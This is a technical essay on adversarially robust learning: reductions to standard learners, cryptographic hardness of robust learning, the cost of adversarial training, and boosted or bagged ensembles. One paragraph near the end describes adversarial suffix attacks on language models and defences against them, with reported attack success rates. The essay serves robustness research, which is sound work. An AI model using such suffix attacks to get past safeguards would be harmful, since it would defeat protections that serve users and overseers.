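A standard learner has difficulty finding the subset. The example with the 999 positive inputs shows that an exact ERM on the inflated set can discard almost half of the data when discarding one example would be enough. An exact ERM can test any given subset with one call on its inflated version. In that example, it would need at most 2,000 calls to try discarding each of the 2,000 examples in turn. But if the best classifier fails on 10 of 1,000 examples, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the 10. If the learner is only approximately right, each test takes a run of ZeroRobustLoss, with up to thousands of calls, instead of one call.

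Using the repeated game to choose the subset does not solve this, because its majority vote may fail to be robust on nearly twice as many examples as necessary, so the guarantee again has a factor of 2. With standard calls, then, the choice is between a search that can take exponentially many calls and a guarantee that may be twice OPT.

The same reduction also works for a learner that has only a mistake oracle. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* uses it to obtain an agnostic algorithm whose sample size depends on d and d* but not on the Littlestone dimension L. The paper also gives a weighted-majority algorithm that avoids the search for a subset. This algorithm needs on the order of m = (L log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples and m² attack queries. For L = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, with constants set to 1, this is about 2,800 examples and 7.6 million queries.

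## Why few calls do not guarantee a fast algorithm

A bound on the number of calls counts each call as one step, however long it takes, and leaves out all the work between calls. In theory, an algorithm is usually considered fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The number of calls is polynomial in this sense, because inputs of n bits have at most 2^n perturbations, so log |U| is at most proportional to n. But *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes tasks that are easy to learn in the standard sense but apparently impossible to learn robustly in polynomial time, even though a robust classifier exists. In their paper on reductions, Montasser and colleagues cite this result as strong evidence that no efficient reduction works in general.

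### Tasks with the label written on the input

Some tasks are easy for a standard learner but hard to learn robustly. Suppose a task has two kinds of input that no fast algorithm can learn to tell apart, plus one added coordinate that contains the label. A standard learner reads that coordinate and makes no errors. If an adversary can change the coordinate, the learner can't rely on it and has to tell the two kinds apart from the rest of the input, which no fast algorithm can learn to do.

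Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, start from two distributions whose first few moments match. For example, one takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and the other takes 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a normal distribution, yet their values are always at least 0.73 apart. Distributions with more values can match more moments, but the gap between their values narrows. Each class is a normal cloud of points in n dimensions, except that along several hidden directions it follows one of the two distributions, with a little noise added. Anyone who knows the directions can tell the classes apart even after a perturbation. With unlimited computing time, about n examples are enough to find the directions.

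The proof of hardness covers algorithms that use statistical queries. Instead of seeing individual examples, such an algorithm picks a function and receives its average over the distribution, up to an error τ. Estimating the average that accurately from examples would take roughly 1/τ² of them. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent work this way. Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust learning takes exponentially many queries, even with exponentially small τ, because one query can expose only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of directions. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't cover other algorithms. At the time, the only known problems where a fast algorithm beat such a bound involved linear equations over finite fields.

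*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers all fast algorithms by using a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. The generator works modulo a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Starting from a square, it repeatedly takes square roots and outputs 1 for an odd root and 0 for an even one. With N = 77 and the starting value 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4 again, so the output is 1100. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find each root modulo 7 and modulo 11 and combine the two. If recognizing squares modulo N is hard without the factors (the quadratic residuosity assumption), then for large N no fast algorithm without the factors can distinguish the output from coin tosses, even given the seed. One class consists of seeds followed by their output, and the other of random strings.

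This version had a gap because the adversary can also change the seed, and recomputing the bits from a wrong seed gives an unrelated string. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that trying every possible correction is fast only for a constant number of changed bits. An error-correcting code solves this by adding redundancy so that the original seed can be recovered.

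Their own main task uses such a code from the start. A pseudorandom function F, with a secret key, assigns to each string x a bit that no fast algorithm can predict from examples. Examples in one class encode x together with F(x), and examples in the other encode x together with the opposite bit. A label bit is placed in front of each encoding. A classifier that has the key can decode the string and recompute F(x), even if the adversary has changed an eighth of all the bits. If the label bit is erased, a learner without the key would have to predict F.

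Degwekar and colleagues also give a task without a label bit. One class contains the strings that satisfy a hidden set of parity checks, each requiring an even number of 1s among certain positions. The other class contains the same strings with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination quickly finds a check on an odd number of positions that separates the classes exactly. But this check typically involves about half of all positions, so a few dozen random flips make its answer no better than chance. The designer has also planted n sparse checks. For n = 3,600, the strings have 28,800 bits and each planted check involves only 19 of them, so 60 random flips make its answer wrong about 4% of the time. An adversary with 60 flips can make at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 of the 3,600 checks wrong, so their majority vote is always right, but finding these sparse checks is hard.

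| Task | What a fast robust classifier tolerates | Why learning one is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | changes of length about (log n)^0.49, for inputs of length about √n | proved, for statistical queries only |
| Square roots modulo N | a constant number of bits | quadratic residuosity |
| Encoded pseudorandom function | an eighth of the bits | one-way functions exist |
| Planted parity checks | about √n of 8n bits | learning parity with noise |

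One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and nearly all cryptography requires them. Learning parity with noise is the problem of distinguishing slightly corrupted codewords of a random code from random strings. A variant of the last task uses a lattice instead of the code and relies on the assumption that a similar problem, learning with errors, is hard.

### The assumptions after the results of late 2026

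In October 2026 an AI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by solving the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time, as Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This does not refute the assumptions in the table, because they exclude only polynomial-time algorithms, and whether P equals NP is still open. For learning parity with noise, algorithms slightly faster than exponential have been known for two decades.

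The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the lattice attack of November 2026 as a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. The lattice variant of the last task uses an unstructured random matrix.

Quadratic residuosity is the most vulnerable assumption, since a large quantum computer could break it by factoring N. In December 2026, *The Record* also reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Without details, outsiders cannot tell whether those discoveries affect this assumption. The separation between standard and robust learning would still hold if the assumption failed, because one-way functions are enough to prove it.

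### Where the reduction gets stuck

Suppose ZeroRobustLoss, the boosting procedure, runs on 1,000 examples of the encoded pseudorandom function, and the adversary may only flip the label bit. Then |U| = 2, so the inflated set has 2,000 entries and boosting takes 852 rounds. Listing the perturbations, sampling from them and checking a classifier on all of them take almost no time.

The problem arises in step 3, the call to A. In the inflated set, every encoded string appears once with each value of the label bit, with the same correct label both times. A classifier that reads the label bit is wrong on exactly half of the entries, so step 4 rejects it. To pass step 4 on such data in general, A would have to predict F. A learner could memorize the 2,000 entries instead, but then im(A) has a VC dimension of at least 1,000, and the sample bound requires many more examples than that.

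So the two results do not conflict, because they use different notions of an easy standard task. The reduction requires A to PAC learn a class C that contains a robust classifier. If C contains only classifiers that read the label bit, A can be fast, but no member of C is robust. If C contains the classifiers that use a key, A must also learn from data with random label bits, which no fast algorithm can do.

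The dimensions in the sample bound are too small to make the robust learner slow. Shattering k classifiers takes 2^k different inputs, so d* is at most n for any class on n-bit inputs. If A describes each classifier it returns in s bits, d is at most about s. So a fast learner for the second choice of C would give a fast robust learner, which the assumption rules out.

If A is fast for the right class and log |U| is moderate, any intractable work must come from handling the perturbations. This happens in the weighted draw in step 3, the error measurement in step 4 and the test of the final vote in step 7.

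Step 7 can be hard even for halfspaces. Suppose the perturbations of a negative input are all 2^n strings of +1s and −1s. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "z₁ or not z₂ or z₃". This clause is true exactly when z₁ − z₂ + z₃ ≥ −1, which describes a halfspace. For a formula with K clauses, combine the K corresponding halfspaces with K − 1 halfspaces that are negative on all the perturbations. The majority vote is positive exactly where all K clauses are true. Testing whether any perturbation fools this vote therefore means deciding whether the formula has a solution, and a polynomial-time test for all such votes would prove that P equals NP. This is so even though each halfspace is easy to test on its own and log₂ |U| is only n. Boosting may never produce such a vote, but its guarantee does not exclude one.

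Drawing entries by trial and error does not solve the problem in step 3 either. This method picks an entry uniformly and keeps it with probability β^c, where c is the number of accepted classifiers that label it correctly. The bound on the total weight implies that the share of entries kept after t rounds is at most 0.921^t. That is about one in 3,600 after 100 rounds and below N^(−9) by the last round, so listing all N entries would be quicker.

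*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 result that fits this second case, about classifiers that output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. Standard PAC learning is fast for these classifiers, because one can treat each product of two coordinates as a new coordinate and solve a linear program. But robust ERM is intractable for them when the adversary may change every coordinate by a bounded amount, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. A single exact call on the inflated set would be enough, but the set is too large to write down.

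### Could natural data be this hard?

Bubeck and colleagues call this the most important question for their thesis that computational limits may explain adversarial examples. All the tasks above are artificial, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of a natural distribution of images.

Degwekar and colleagues suggest that fast robust learners for natural tasks may exist but have not yet been found. Their argument is that if a task has a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn, applying the adversary's perturbations to both classes produces two distributions with an unusual property. The distributions must differ greatly, because the robust classifier separates them, but no fast algorithm can tell them apart from samples alone. Any such pair yields a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would find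 it very surprising if photographs of everyday objects provided cryptography in this way.

The argument by Degwekar and colleagues requires one fast adversary whose perturbations defeat every fast learner. Real attacks usually search for a perturbation that fools one particular classifier, and they do not know whether hardness against such attacks also implies cryptography. The optimistic reading therefore does not cover the kind of adversary that matters most in practice.

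### Halfspaces, where every step is fast

Let a halfspace label x positive when the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is above zero, and let the adversary change each coordinate by at most γ. The worst change moves every coordinate against its weight, which costs γ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With labels y = ±1, the halfspace is therefore robust on (x, y) exactly when

y (w·x) > γ (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

For w = (3, −1), the positive input (2, 1) has score 5. With γ = 1, the adversary can lower the score by at most 4, by changing the input to (1, 2), so the score is still 1 and the label stays positive. With γ = 1.25, the adversary can lower the score to 0, and the classifier fails.

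The same formula works for other norms if we replace the sum with the dual norm of w, which is the most that a change of size 1 in x can change the score. For Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the length of w, and the condition holds exactly when x is on the correct side of the boundary and more than γ away from it. We can therefore check for a robust error at x by checking its margin, which takes one pass over the coordinates.

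Finding a robust halfspace is also fast. With bounded changes per coordinate, introduce an unknown uᵢ for each |wᵢ| and require

uᵢ ≥ wᵢ, uᵢ ≥ −wᵢ and y (w·x) − γ (u₁ + … + uₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This is a linear program. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels it has 1,568 unknowns and 2,568 inequalities, even though each image has infinitely many perturbations.

Montasser and colleagues extend this to any convex perturbation sets that have a fast separation oracle. Given a point, the oracle either confirms that it belongs to U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating it from U(x). The algorithm proposes a halfspace w and searches for a perturbation z that w misclassifies. Every robust halfspace w′ must satisfy y (w′·z) > 0, and w does not, so z rules out a region of candidates. The ellipsoid method always proposes the centre of the region that remains, so each attack removes a fixed fraction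 of that region and the number of proposals is on the order of n²b, where b is the number of bits of precision. By contrast, the loop that attacks and retrains a cut could need |U| attacks, because each one might move the cut by a single step.

The separation oracle is close to necessary, since any fast way to compute a halfspace's robust error on an example yields an approximate separation oracle. Requiring the perturbation set to be convex doesn't really restrict the result, because a halfspace that correctly classifies a set of perturbations of an example also correctly classifies every weighted average of them.

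No vote is needed for new examples if all inputs have the same convex, symmetric set of possible changes. The robust-loss class of halfspaces then has VC dimension at most n + 1. This method requires robustly realizable data. If noise flips each label with a fixed probability below 1/2, Montasser and colleagues use a different algorithm for changes of bounded norm. It replaces the margin condition with a convex loss, which it minimizes with a variant of stochastic gradient descent. The guarantee then holds only for changes that are slightly smaller. With arbitrary label errors, even standard learning of halfspaces is intractable.

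### From fast robust ERM to fast robust learning

Montasser concludes from the 2026 theorem on bagging that if robust ERM is fast for a class and its perturbation sets, and the data are robustly realizable, then robust PAC learning is fast too. Bagging makes on the order of d* calls to robust ERM. It avoids the 3-SAT problem in step 7 because it never has to test the final vote on the perturbations.

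Since d* is at most n for n-bit inputs, the number of calls is always polynomial in the input length, but it can still be large. A greyscale image of 784 pixels with 256 levels takes 6,272 bits, so for an arbitrary class the guarantee may require about 100,000 runs of robust ERM at 99% confidence. The method is practical only if d* is much smaller than n.

For the agnostic setting, Montasser adds the condition that one can quickly compute the robust error of any classifier in the class. This condition looks too weak for the algorithm as he describes it. The algorithm's boosting loop must compute which examples a majority vote is robust on, and the 3-SAT construction shows that this can be intractable for votes of halfspaces even when it is easy for each halfspace.

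## What the bounds say about the cost of adversarial training

Bagging requires robust ERM, but nobody knows a fast, exact version of it for neural networks. Practitioners use adversarial training instead, which attacks a network throughout training and adjusts it to withstand the attacks. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, describe the most common version. It divides the training set into small batches and does the following for each batch:

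1. Move every input to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss. The loss is a smooth measure of error, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient.
3. Take a small step in that direction. If the result lies outside the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest allowed point.
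4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K steps.
5. Update the network's weights once, using the perturbed inputs and their original labels.

The attack in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. For a halfspace, a single step is enough. In the earlier example with weights (3, −1), a full step from the input (2, 1) reaches the worst perturbation, (1, 2). In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the attack needs several steps and may still miss perturbations that the network misclassifies.

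### How it differs from the reductions

Montasser and colleagues write that adversarial training fits exactly into their setting with a mistake oracle. This is true only if the attack never misses, and a longer attack may succeed where PGD finds nothing. The other steps differ too:

| | Boosting with ZeroRobustLoss | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of perturbations | a full list, or weighted draws | K gradient steps against the current network |
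| Use of the learner | a complete training run in every round | one small weight update per batch |
| Memory of past mistakes | a weight for every perturbation | only the network's current weights |
| Final classifier | a vote | one network |
| Guarantee on the training set | zero robust error, if the data are realizable | none |

Adversarial training is closer to the algorithm that combines an online learner with a mistake oracle. Both attack the current classifier, correct it with the perturbation they find and continue from the updated classifier. The online algorithm has a guarantee because its learner can make at most M mistakes. Gradient descent has no such guarantee for neural networks. An ideal online learner could achieve an M no larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers. For a network with 11 million 32-bit weights, this bound is 352 million mistakes, while 100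 passes of adversarial training over 50,000 images involve 5 million attacks.

Adversarial training also only approximates robust ERM. It lowers the average loss on the perturbations its attack finds, but the attack may miss the perturbation with the highest loss, and the weight updates may not reach the lowest average loss. The theorem on bagging therefore does not cover a vote of adversarially trained networks unless each network withstands every perturbation of its own training examples.

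### Measured costs

As a rough rule, adversarial training with K attack steps takes K + 1 times as long as standard training, because each batch needs K gradients for the attack and one for the update. With 20 steps, that is a factor of 21, but the real factor can be much smaller. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports times for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on one graphics card. An epoch (one pass over the training set) took 19.25 seconds with standard training and 123.85 seconds with a 20-step attack, which is 6.4 times as long.

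Each attack step therefore added about 5.2 seconds per epoch, or 27% of a standard epoch. The rule overestimates this partly because an attack needs the gradient only for the input, and leaving out the gradient for the weights saves roughly a third of the arithmetic. Other work, such as loading the data, happens only once per batch, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

The attack accounts for 84% of the adversarial epoch, so most attempts to speed up adversarial training reduce the computation each attack needs or run the attack less often. Abernethy and colleagues mention two early attempts. The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues (2019) repeats each batch several times and uses each gradient computation both to update the weights and to improve the attack. Wong and colleagues (2020) used a single attack step from a random starting point, for which the rule gives a factor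 of 2.

Recent methods save less time, but they still use a full multi-step attack. *Ignition Phase* replaces the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs with standard training, which saves between 8% and 25% of the training time. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concentrates on a selected share of the examples. When that share was 20%, training an 18-layer network took 15.95 minutes instead of 36.63 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 114 minutes instead of 230 on the larger Tiny-ImageNet. The paper also reports higher robust accuracy (one minus robust error, estimated here by attacks) than full PGD training on both datasets.

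The slowdown can be smaller for small models. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), robust training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, took 4.69 milliseconds per batch, compared with 2.48 for standard training. This is a factor of 1.9, but it may be an underestimate because the standard training code was less optimized.

All these factors compare networks of the same size. Abernethy and colleagues point out that adversarial training usually needs a larger network, which requires more computation. Adversarial training also achieves only limited robustness. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, a PGD-trained network with 110 layers had 46% accuracy when the attack could shift each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 256. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best robust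 accuracy on a public leaderboard in 2022 was about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet.

For language models, the choice of attack affects both how much computing adversarial training takes and how robust the model becomes. An attacker can add a suffix to a prompt, but finding an effective one requires a search over discrete tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by perturbing the model's internal activations during training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tests such methods on short prompts of 12 to 20 tokens with suffixes of 10 tokens. The suffix attack still succeeded 88% of the time against full latent training and 52% of the time against the paper's variant, which needs less computing. Training directly on suffixes found by the search gave the strongest defence on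 this task. The whole project took about 800 hours on several kinds of graphics card, but this total covers many experiments, so it does not show how much more computing adversarial training needs than standard training.

### The bounds for a set of real images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colours per pixel, each image consists of 3,072 values. If the adversary may shift each value by any whole number from −8 to 8, then |U| = 17^3072, a number with 3,780 digits. The bound on boosting rounds depends on

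ln N = ln 50,000 + 3,072 × ln 17 ≈ 10.8 + 8,703.6 ≈ 8,714.

One run of ZeroRobustLoss therefore takes 112 ln N rounds, or about 976,000. The two-loop algorithm makes up to the square of that number of accepted calls, or about 950 billion. The number of images hardly matters, since doubling it would add only 78 rounds to a single loop.

At the speeds reported in *Ignition Phase*, 100 epochs of standard training take 32 minutes and 100 epochs of adversarial training take 3.4 hours. If every call were a standard run of this length, one run of ZeroRobustLoss would take about 60 years, and the two loops would take 58 million years. A call only has to reach an error of 1/3, so it could be much shorter. But even with one epoch per call, ZeroRobustLoss would take seven months.

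These figures are a poor guide to how much computation it takes to make a real network robust, because they are upper bounds proved with almost no assumptions about the learner. Under those assumptions, the learner could fail on one set of perturbations in one round and an unrelated set in the next. A real network tends to label neighbouring images alike, so correcting its answer on one perturbation often corrects many others. Halfspaces are an extreme case, since one linear program can replace all the rounds.

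Larger boosting steps would also lower the bound, to 328,000 rounds for the same majority of 5/9 or 148,000 for a bare majority.

In another respect, the count understates the computation required, because it leaves out the search for perturbations, which takes up most of the time in adversarial training.

The lower bound does not show that the large number of calls is necessary either, because the theorem requires a domain of at least |U|^(10|U|) inputs. There are 256^3072 possible CIFAR-10 images, which is enough only for perturbation sets of up to 298 images. If each returned classifier may have an error of 1/3, the formula gives at most four calls for sets that small. It would give about 4,860 calls for the CIFAR-10 adversary if the theorem applied. Even the weaker version, for a reduction that sees only the perturbations of its training examples, would need roughly |U|^10 inputs. For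 the CIFAR-10 adversary, that number has 37,800 digits, while the number of possible images has 7,399.

For CIFAR-10, the theory shows that 976,000 calls are enough to fit the training set robustly if the data are realizable and the learner meets its guarantee, but not that more than a few are necessary. The observed factor of 6.4 neither confirms nor contradicts the theory, because adversarial training achieves less than the theorem guarantees and can change the learner's internals.

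In text, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 possible suffixes of 10 tokens. With 1,000 prompts and each answer classed as safe or unsafe, the bound is about 13,700 rounds. This is still impractical for a large language model, but it is only 1.4% of the bound for CIFAR-10, because the adversary controls ten tokens instead of thousands of pixel values.

### Boosting a learner that is barely robust

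The number of calls can be much lower if the learner is already robust on part of the data. Blum and colleagues study learners that return classifiers with low error on unperturbed inputs, but that are robust on only a small fraction β of the distribution. They call a classifier robust at x if it gives the same label to x and to every input that shares a perturbation with x. If the adversary can move an input by a distance γ, the classifier must give the same label to every input within 2γ of x.

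Their algorithm, β-RoBoost, works as follows:

1. Call the learner on random examples.
2. Draw new examples, keeping only those that the classifiers so far do not protect, and call the learner on these.
3. Repeat step 2 until there have been T = ln(2/ε)/β calls.
4. To classify an altered input z, look at all the inputs from which the adversary could have made z. If the first classifier gives them all the same label, return that label. Otherwise try the second classifier, and so on.

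Step 4 is the reason for the double distance. Suppose the first classifier gives the same label to everything within 2γ of x, and the adversary moves x to some z within γ. Every input the adversary could have moved to z is then within 2γ of x, so the classifier gives them all the same label and returns an answer. Since x is one of these inputs, the answer is the classifier's label for x, and it can be wrong only if the classifier is wrong on x.

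Each call protects at least a share β of the examples that are still unprotected, so at most ε/2 of the distribution remains unprotected after T calls. If each classifier has a standard error of at most βε/2 on the examples it was meant for, their mistakes together add at most another ε/2. For β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this takes 30 calls, each with a standard error of at most 0.5%. The bound on labeled examples is about 1,200 times the number needed for one call.

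The number of calls does not depend on |U|, because the learner already protects each example against all its perturbations. Robustness at the ordinary distance would not be enough when β is 1/2 or less. The earlier example with a coin flip for each shared point z proves this, because its random classifiers are robust on half the distribution on average. When β is above 1/2, ordinary boosting works at that distance.

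Montasser tested β-RoBoost with linear support vector machines, which look for a halfspace that separates the classes by a wide margin. The learner trains without perturbed inputs, so its robustness comes only from the margin. One dataset was MNIST, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The other was a set of artificial points in two interlocking half-moons. The adversary could move each input by a limited Euclidean distance.

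| Data | Distance | Robust accuracy, one call | Robust accuracy, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.1 | 84.78% | 89.86% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 73.9% | 80.05% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 48.1% | 70.12% |

The last row is the most interesting because the single classifier is robust on less than half of the examples, too few for the usual guarantee of boosting on robust error to apply. Of the experiments on combining models discussed here, this one is also the closest to a reduction to standard learning. But for halfspaces we can tell from the margin exactly which examples are robust, and neural networks have no equally simple check.

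For networks, Blum and colleagues suggest adversarial training at twice the target distance, then further rounds on the examples where the trained network is not robust. The CIFAR-10 tests by Abernethy and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the compute this would take. At a distance of 16 levels, twice the usual 8, PGD training reached a robust accuracy of 28.9%. If β stayed at 0.289 in every round, 11 calls would be enough for a robust error of 10%. At 6.4 standard runs per call, this would take about as much compute as 70 standard runs, assuming that each call uses the same amount of data.

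However, I don't expect those conditions to hold, because each network would need a standard error of at most 1.4%, and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 usually have a much higher error. Later rounds would also contain only the examples on which earlier networks failed, and Blum and colleagues leave open whether adversarial training keeps making progress on such examples.

### Ensembles of robust networks

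Abernethy and colleagues boosted networks that were already adversarially trained. For two classes, their theorem requires a learner that can keep robust error a fixed amount below 1/2 for any weighting of the examples. In the experiments, each new network starts from the parameters of the previous one and trains for twice as many epochs. On CIFAR-10, the five networks trained for 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 epochs.

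The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with ten random restarts. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

| Largest shift, in levels | One ResNet-110 | Five ResNet-20 | Five ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 69.2% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| 8 | 46% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| 16 | 28.9% | 27.4% | 29.7% |

The ensemble of ResNet-32 networks is slightly better at every size of attack. The ensemble of ResNet-20 networks is worse at three of the four, although the paper describes the ensembles as better in each case. The main benefit is faster training. The ensembles took a fraction of the large network's training time because their individual networks are much smaller.

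The algorithm in these experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. To save memory and time, it attacks only the newest network during training and uses the earlier networks' scores on the unaltered input. An adversary can attack all five networks at once, so the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting ensemble is robust. A separate experiment measured certified accuracy, which does not depend on a particular attack, and found that the five ResNet-32 networks stayed within about two percentage points of a larger single network on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

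Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, show that boosting works under a weaker condition than that of Abernethy and colleagues. It needs only that, for any weights on the individual perturbations, some available classifier does slightly better than chance. The earlier example with perturbations a, b and c meets this condition but not the stronger one, because every classifier there has robust error 1. ZeroRobustLoss relies on the same property. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no boosting method can guarantee a perfectly robust fit to the training set if this condition is weakened further.

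They report that their method outperforms both large single networks and the method of Abernethy and colleagues. Such results need caution, because a stronger attack may lower the measured robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that stronger attacks had already defeated many ensemble defences. They broke another one themselves and called the design of robust ensembles "pretty much unsolved".

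Bagging may also work poorly with neural networks. Abernethy and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial examples often carry over between independently trained networks, so the networks that vote may fail on the same examples. Each network would also have less data to train on. With 50,000 images, an average bootstrap in Montasser's algorithm contains only about 19,750 different ones. The networks could train in parallel, but each might be less robust than a network trained on all the images.

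### The cost of a vote in use

Standard and adversarial training both produce one network, so networks of equal size need the same compute per prediction. An ensemble that votes has to run every member. Five ResNet-32 networks have 160 layers in total, compared with 110 for the single network, so the more robust ensemble needs roughly 1.5 times the compute per prediction. The five ResNet-20 networks have 100 layers in total and need slightly less than the single network.

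The votes in the theory can be far larger, with about 3,240 members after thinning when d* = 10. At 1.6 milliseconds per prediction, the standard speed on MNIST in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, a vote of five would take 8 milliseconds and a vote of 3,240 about 5 seconds if the members ran one after another. Some other defences also take seconds. The same paper describes one that leaves training unchanged, runs at prediction time and takes 2.47 seconds per input.

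β-RoBoost has a further cost, because step 4 must check a whole neighbourhood of the input before it can accept a label. For halfspaces this takes one margin calculation, but for networks it requires a certification method, which may need many predictions per input. Montasser considers efficient certification necessary for efficient robust learning in general, since without it a learner cannot even compute its robust error.

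Testing an ensemble also takes longer. An attack with 20 steps and ten restarts needs 200 gradients per example for one network and 1,000 for five. Abernethy and colleagues suggest distillation, which trains one smaller network to imitate the ensemble. Predictions would then take less computation, but the new network would need its own robustness tests because its predictions may differ from the ensemble's vote on some perturbed inputs.

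### How far the theory can guide practice

The reviewers of the 2020 paper by Montasser and colleagues liked the question but were less sure that the answer was useful. One wrote that inflating the training set is impractical for the perturbation sets that most researchers study, and doubted that the model captures what matters in experiments. Another described the result as far from computationally relevant. Montasser and colleagues call their results mostly theoretical but expect them to lead to practical methods.

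These doubts are justified when the bounds are used to estimate compute. The bounds apply to the number of training runs, but the extra compute in adversarial training goes mostly to searching for perturbations. Halving the time spent on this search would save a lot of time without changing the number of calls to the learner.

The bounds on the number of training examples are no better as forecasts. A compression bound for 50,000 images guarantees nothing once the classifier depends on more than about 4,230 of them, and adversarial training normally uses them all. Bagging needs about d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the robust error. The VC dimension of a network is usually at least comparable to its number of weights, so a network with 11 million weights would need hundreds of millions of images to reach a robust error of 5%. Abernethy and colleagues omit such bounds because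 they are too loose even for standard training of deep networks.

Another reviewer objected that real data are rarely realizable, but accepted after the reply that realizability is not a strong assumption for deep networks. I think this reply only partly answers the objection. A network large enough to fit every perturbation of the training images usually has too high a VC dimension for the sample bounds to give a useful guarantee for new images. A smaller network may have a useful bound but may not fit the training images robustly.

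The theory is more useful for choosing what to try. It gives a reason to combine classifiers even when each is easy to fool, and the result on barely robust learners gives a reason to train at twice the target distance. The severe overfitting that Montasser cites in adversarial training may come from relying on a single classifier or from having too few images. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to compare a vote among classifiers with a single network trained on the same images for the same total time, and attack the vote as a whole.
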